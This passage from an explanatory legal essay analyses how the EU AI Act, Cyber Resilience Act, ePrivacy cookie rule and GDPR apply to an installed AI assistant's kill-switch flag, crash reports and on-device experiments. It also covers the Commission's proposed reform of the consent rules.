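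Read literally, the AI Act's monitoring duty in Article 72 has applied since August. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk and the standards that monitoring is meant to check, so the duty probably has little effect until December 2027. The Commission's guidance on how to plan the monitoring isn't due until September 2027.

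Both Acts have lighter requirements for older products. Under the AI Act, a provider that put a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Feature flags complicate this, because a vendor can change what a system does without releasing a new version. Turning off a faulty feature presumably isn't a significant change, but turning on a new method of ranking job applicants might be, even if the code was already in the product before the deadline. A regulator would then have to decide whether the dormant code was part of the original design.

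The Cyber Resilience Act's update and monitoring requirements will apply to products sold before December 11, 2027, only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterward, but the reporting duty already covers those products. One of the Act's examples of a severe incident is an attacker putting malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates.

### When a vendor needs consent

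Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, often called the cookie law, requires the user's consent for storing information on their device or reading information already there, unless an exemption applies. In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, treats the device as part of the user's private life and applies the rule to technologies other than cookies (EDPB, 2024).

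The rule also covers information that isn't personal, as National Law Review's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Scope of ePrivacy Directive* (2024) explains. Storing a flag such as "attachments: off" falls under the rule even though the flag reveals nothing about anyone. JD Supra's *A cookie is not just a cookie*, on the 2023 draft of the guidelines, adds that a company can gain access to information by instructing the device to send it, which is how most telemetry works.

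Some lawyers think the board interprets the cookie rule too broadly. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) warns that the board's wide definitions may have unintended consequences. LexisNexis' *EDPB’s final EU ePrivacy Article 5(3) ‘cookie rule’ Guidelines* (2024) makes a similar criticism and finds that the final text differs little from the draft. It also discusses differences between countries, so the rule may not apply to a vendor in the same way everywhere in the EU.

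The directive has two exemptions. One covers storage or access whose only purpose is to transmit a communication. The other covers whatever is "strictly necessary" for an online service that the user has explicitly requested. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 04/2012 on Cookie Consent Exemption* (2012), from the board's predecessor, turns the second exemption into two tests:

1. The user has asked for a specific function.
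2. That function wouldn't work without the stored information.

A cookie that remembers the contents of a shopping basket passes both tests. If one identifier serves several purposes, the company needs consent unless every purpose qualifies. The regulators also judge necessity from the user's point of view, not the company's, according to the summary in W3C's *Art 29 WP Opinion*.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies when the data is personal. It requires a legal basis for using the data, such as consent or a legal obligation, so a provider's duty to monitor a high-risk system might justify its use of personal data under the GDPR. But that duty isn't one of the two exemptions in Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, and the amended AI Act states that it doesn't affect either privacy law. The provider would still need consent to read monitoring data from a user's device,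 unless it could show that the reading was strictly necessary for the service.

Where the law requires consent, the user has to agree by a positive act. An opt-out like Claude Code's, which leaves telemetry on until the user turns it off, doesn't meet that standard. A vendor that relies on an opt-out would need to show that an exemption covers the data.

### Fetching a kill-switch flag

Suppose an installed AI assistant can tidy a user's files. Every hour it downloads a flag that can switch the tidying feature off. It sends the vendor a report when it crashes, and for an experiment it logs which of two versions of the feature the user received. The conclusions below are inferences from the tests that regulators wrote mainly with websites in mind.

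Downloading the flag stores information on the device, so Article 5(3) applies. Whether the flag is exempt is the hardest of the three questions. On a strict reading, it would fail the second test because the assistant can work without it by using its built-in default. The vendor would then need consent.

The vendor's better argument is that the 2012 opinion exempts cookies that detect repeated failed logins, even though people could log in without them. This suggests that protecting a service can be part of providing it. Someone who asks an assistant to tidy their files presumably also wants it to stop if it starts deleting the wrong ones. The argument is much weaker for a flag that enforces the vendor's license terms, since that mainly protects the vendor.

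The Cyber Resilience Act gives the vendor some support, since it would be strange for one European law to require security updates by default and another to forbid downloading them until the user agrees. But the Act's update requirement doesn't add an exemption to the ePrivacy Directive, and a flag may not count as an update.

The vendor has a stronger claim to the exemption if it sends every user the same small file, because the request then needs no user identifier. If the vendor uses an identifier that also sorts people into experiments, the rule about multiple purposes removes the exemption, even if the emergency function alone would have qualified.

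### Sending a crash report

The vendor's program reads information about the device and sends it in the crash report, which is access under the board's interpretation. The assistant can run without sending the report, which mainly helps the vendor. The report therefore seems to fail the test of strict necessity, so the vendor should ask the user first. The 2012 opinion reached the same conclusion about a website's own visitor statistics, although it described the privacy risk as limited if the site had proper safeguards.

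A user's assistant will restart after a crash whether or not the report is sent, so the vendor can argue only that crash reports help provide the working assistant that users in general want. The vendor has a stronger case if the user clicks a button asking for help with the crash, because the user has then requested a diagnosis. If the report contains file names or parts of a conversation, the GDPR also requires the vendor to limit it to what the diagnosis needs.

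Adding noise to reports or using secure aggregation doesn't remove the need for consent under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, because the device still sends information. These methods may make the GDPR easier to satisfy, but a vendor that learns only the total number of crashes needs the same consent as one that uploads the contents of the computer's memory. This is a weakness in the rule, because it gives vendors little reason to choose the less intrusive method.

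Vendors have more freedom to monitor faults on their own servers. If the assistant's request to the model fails there, the vendor can count the failure without reading anything further from the device. European law therefore makes a hosted chatbot easier to monitor than an installed program, although the GDPR still applies if the record of the failure is linked to an account.

### Logging the experiment

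Consent is most clearly necessary for the experiment log. The user didn't ask to join an experiment, and the tidying feature would work without one. If the assistant stores a group number on the device and reports it back, neither exemption applies. Using the same number to keep the user logged in wouldn't remove the need for consent, because the experiment is a separate purpose.

The law is less clear if the vendor runs the experiment entirely on its servers, for example by assigning people to groups by account and changing only the instructions its servers give the model. Nothing about the experiment would then be stored on the device or read from it. The main question would be whether the GDPR lets the vendor rely on its legitimate interest in improving the product, in which case users could object, or requires it to get their consent.

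| Data flow | Does Article 5(3) apply? | Does the vendor need consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the kill-switch flag | Yes | Disputed, but the case for an exemption is good if the flag only protects the user |
| Sending the crash report | Yes | Probably, unless the user asks for help |
| Logging the experiment on the device | Yes | Yes |
| Running the experiment only on servers | Probably not | Depends on the GDPR |

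The vendor also has to let users refuse crash reports without losing the emergency flag, because under the GDPR people must be free to refuse consent. If the two were tied together, users might agree to crash reports only to stay protected, much as some Firefox users turned on telemetry in 2019 to get their add-ons back. A regulator could find that such consent wasn't freely given.

### The proposed reform

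In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the consent rule for individuals' devices into the GDPR and allowing more uses without consent, according to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*. RTÉ reported that the digital-rights network EDRi objected that the exceptions would let companies get personal data from devices without permission.

The Commission also wanted to let people refuse tracking through an automatic signal, which would have given legal force to something like the `DO_NOT_TRACK` setting. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reports that national governments had removed the signal from their draft by June 2026.

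Those governments agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It would allow some measurement of advertising without consent and make websites wait four months after a user refuses before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). If that wait also covered installed software, an assistant whose user had refused to send crash reports couldn't ask again after every crash. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the governments want to make data easier to use in most cases, often by reducing privacy, and to open personal data to AI training.

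The European Parliament must also agree. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October. Parliament had no position when Rijo wrote on October 25. The EU's national leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026.

New exemptions could make the most difference to the assistant's crash reports. For example, an exemption for a company's own aggregate statistics could let the vendor count crashes without asking for consent, though a full report containing file names would still need it.
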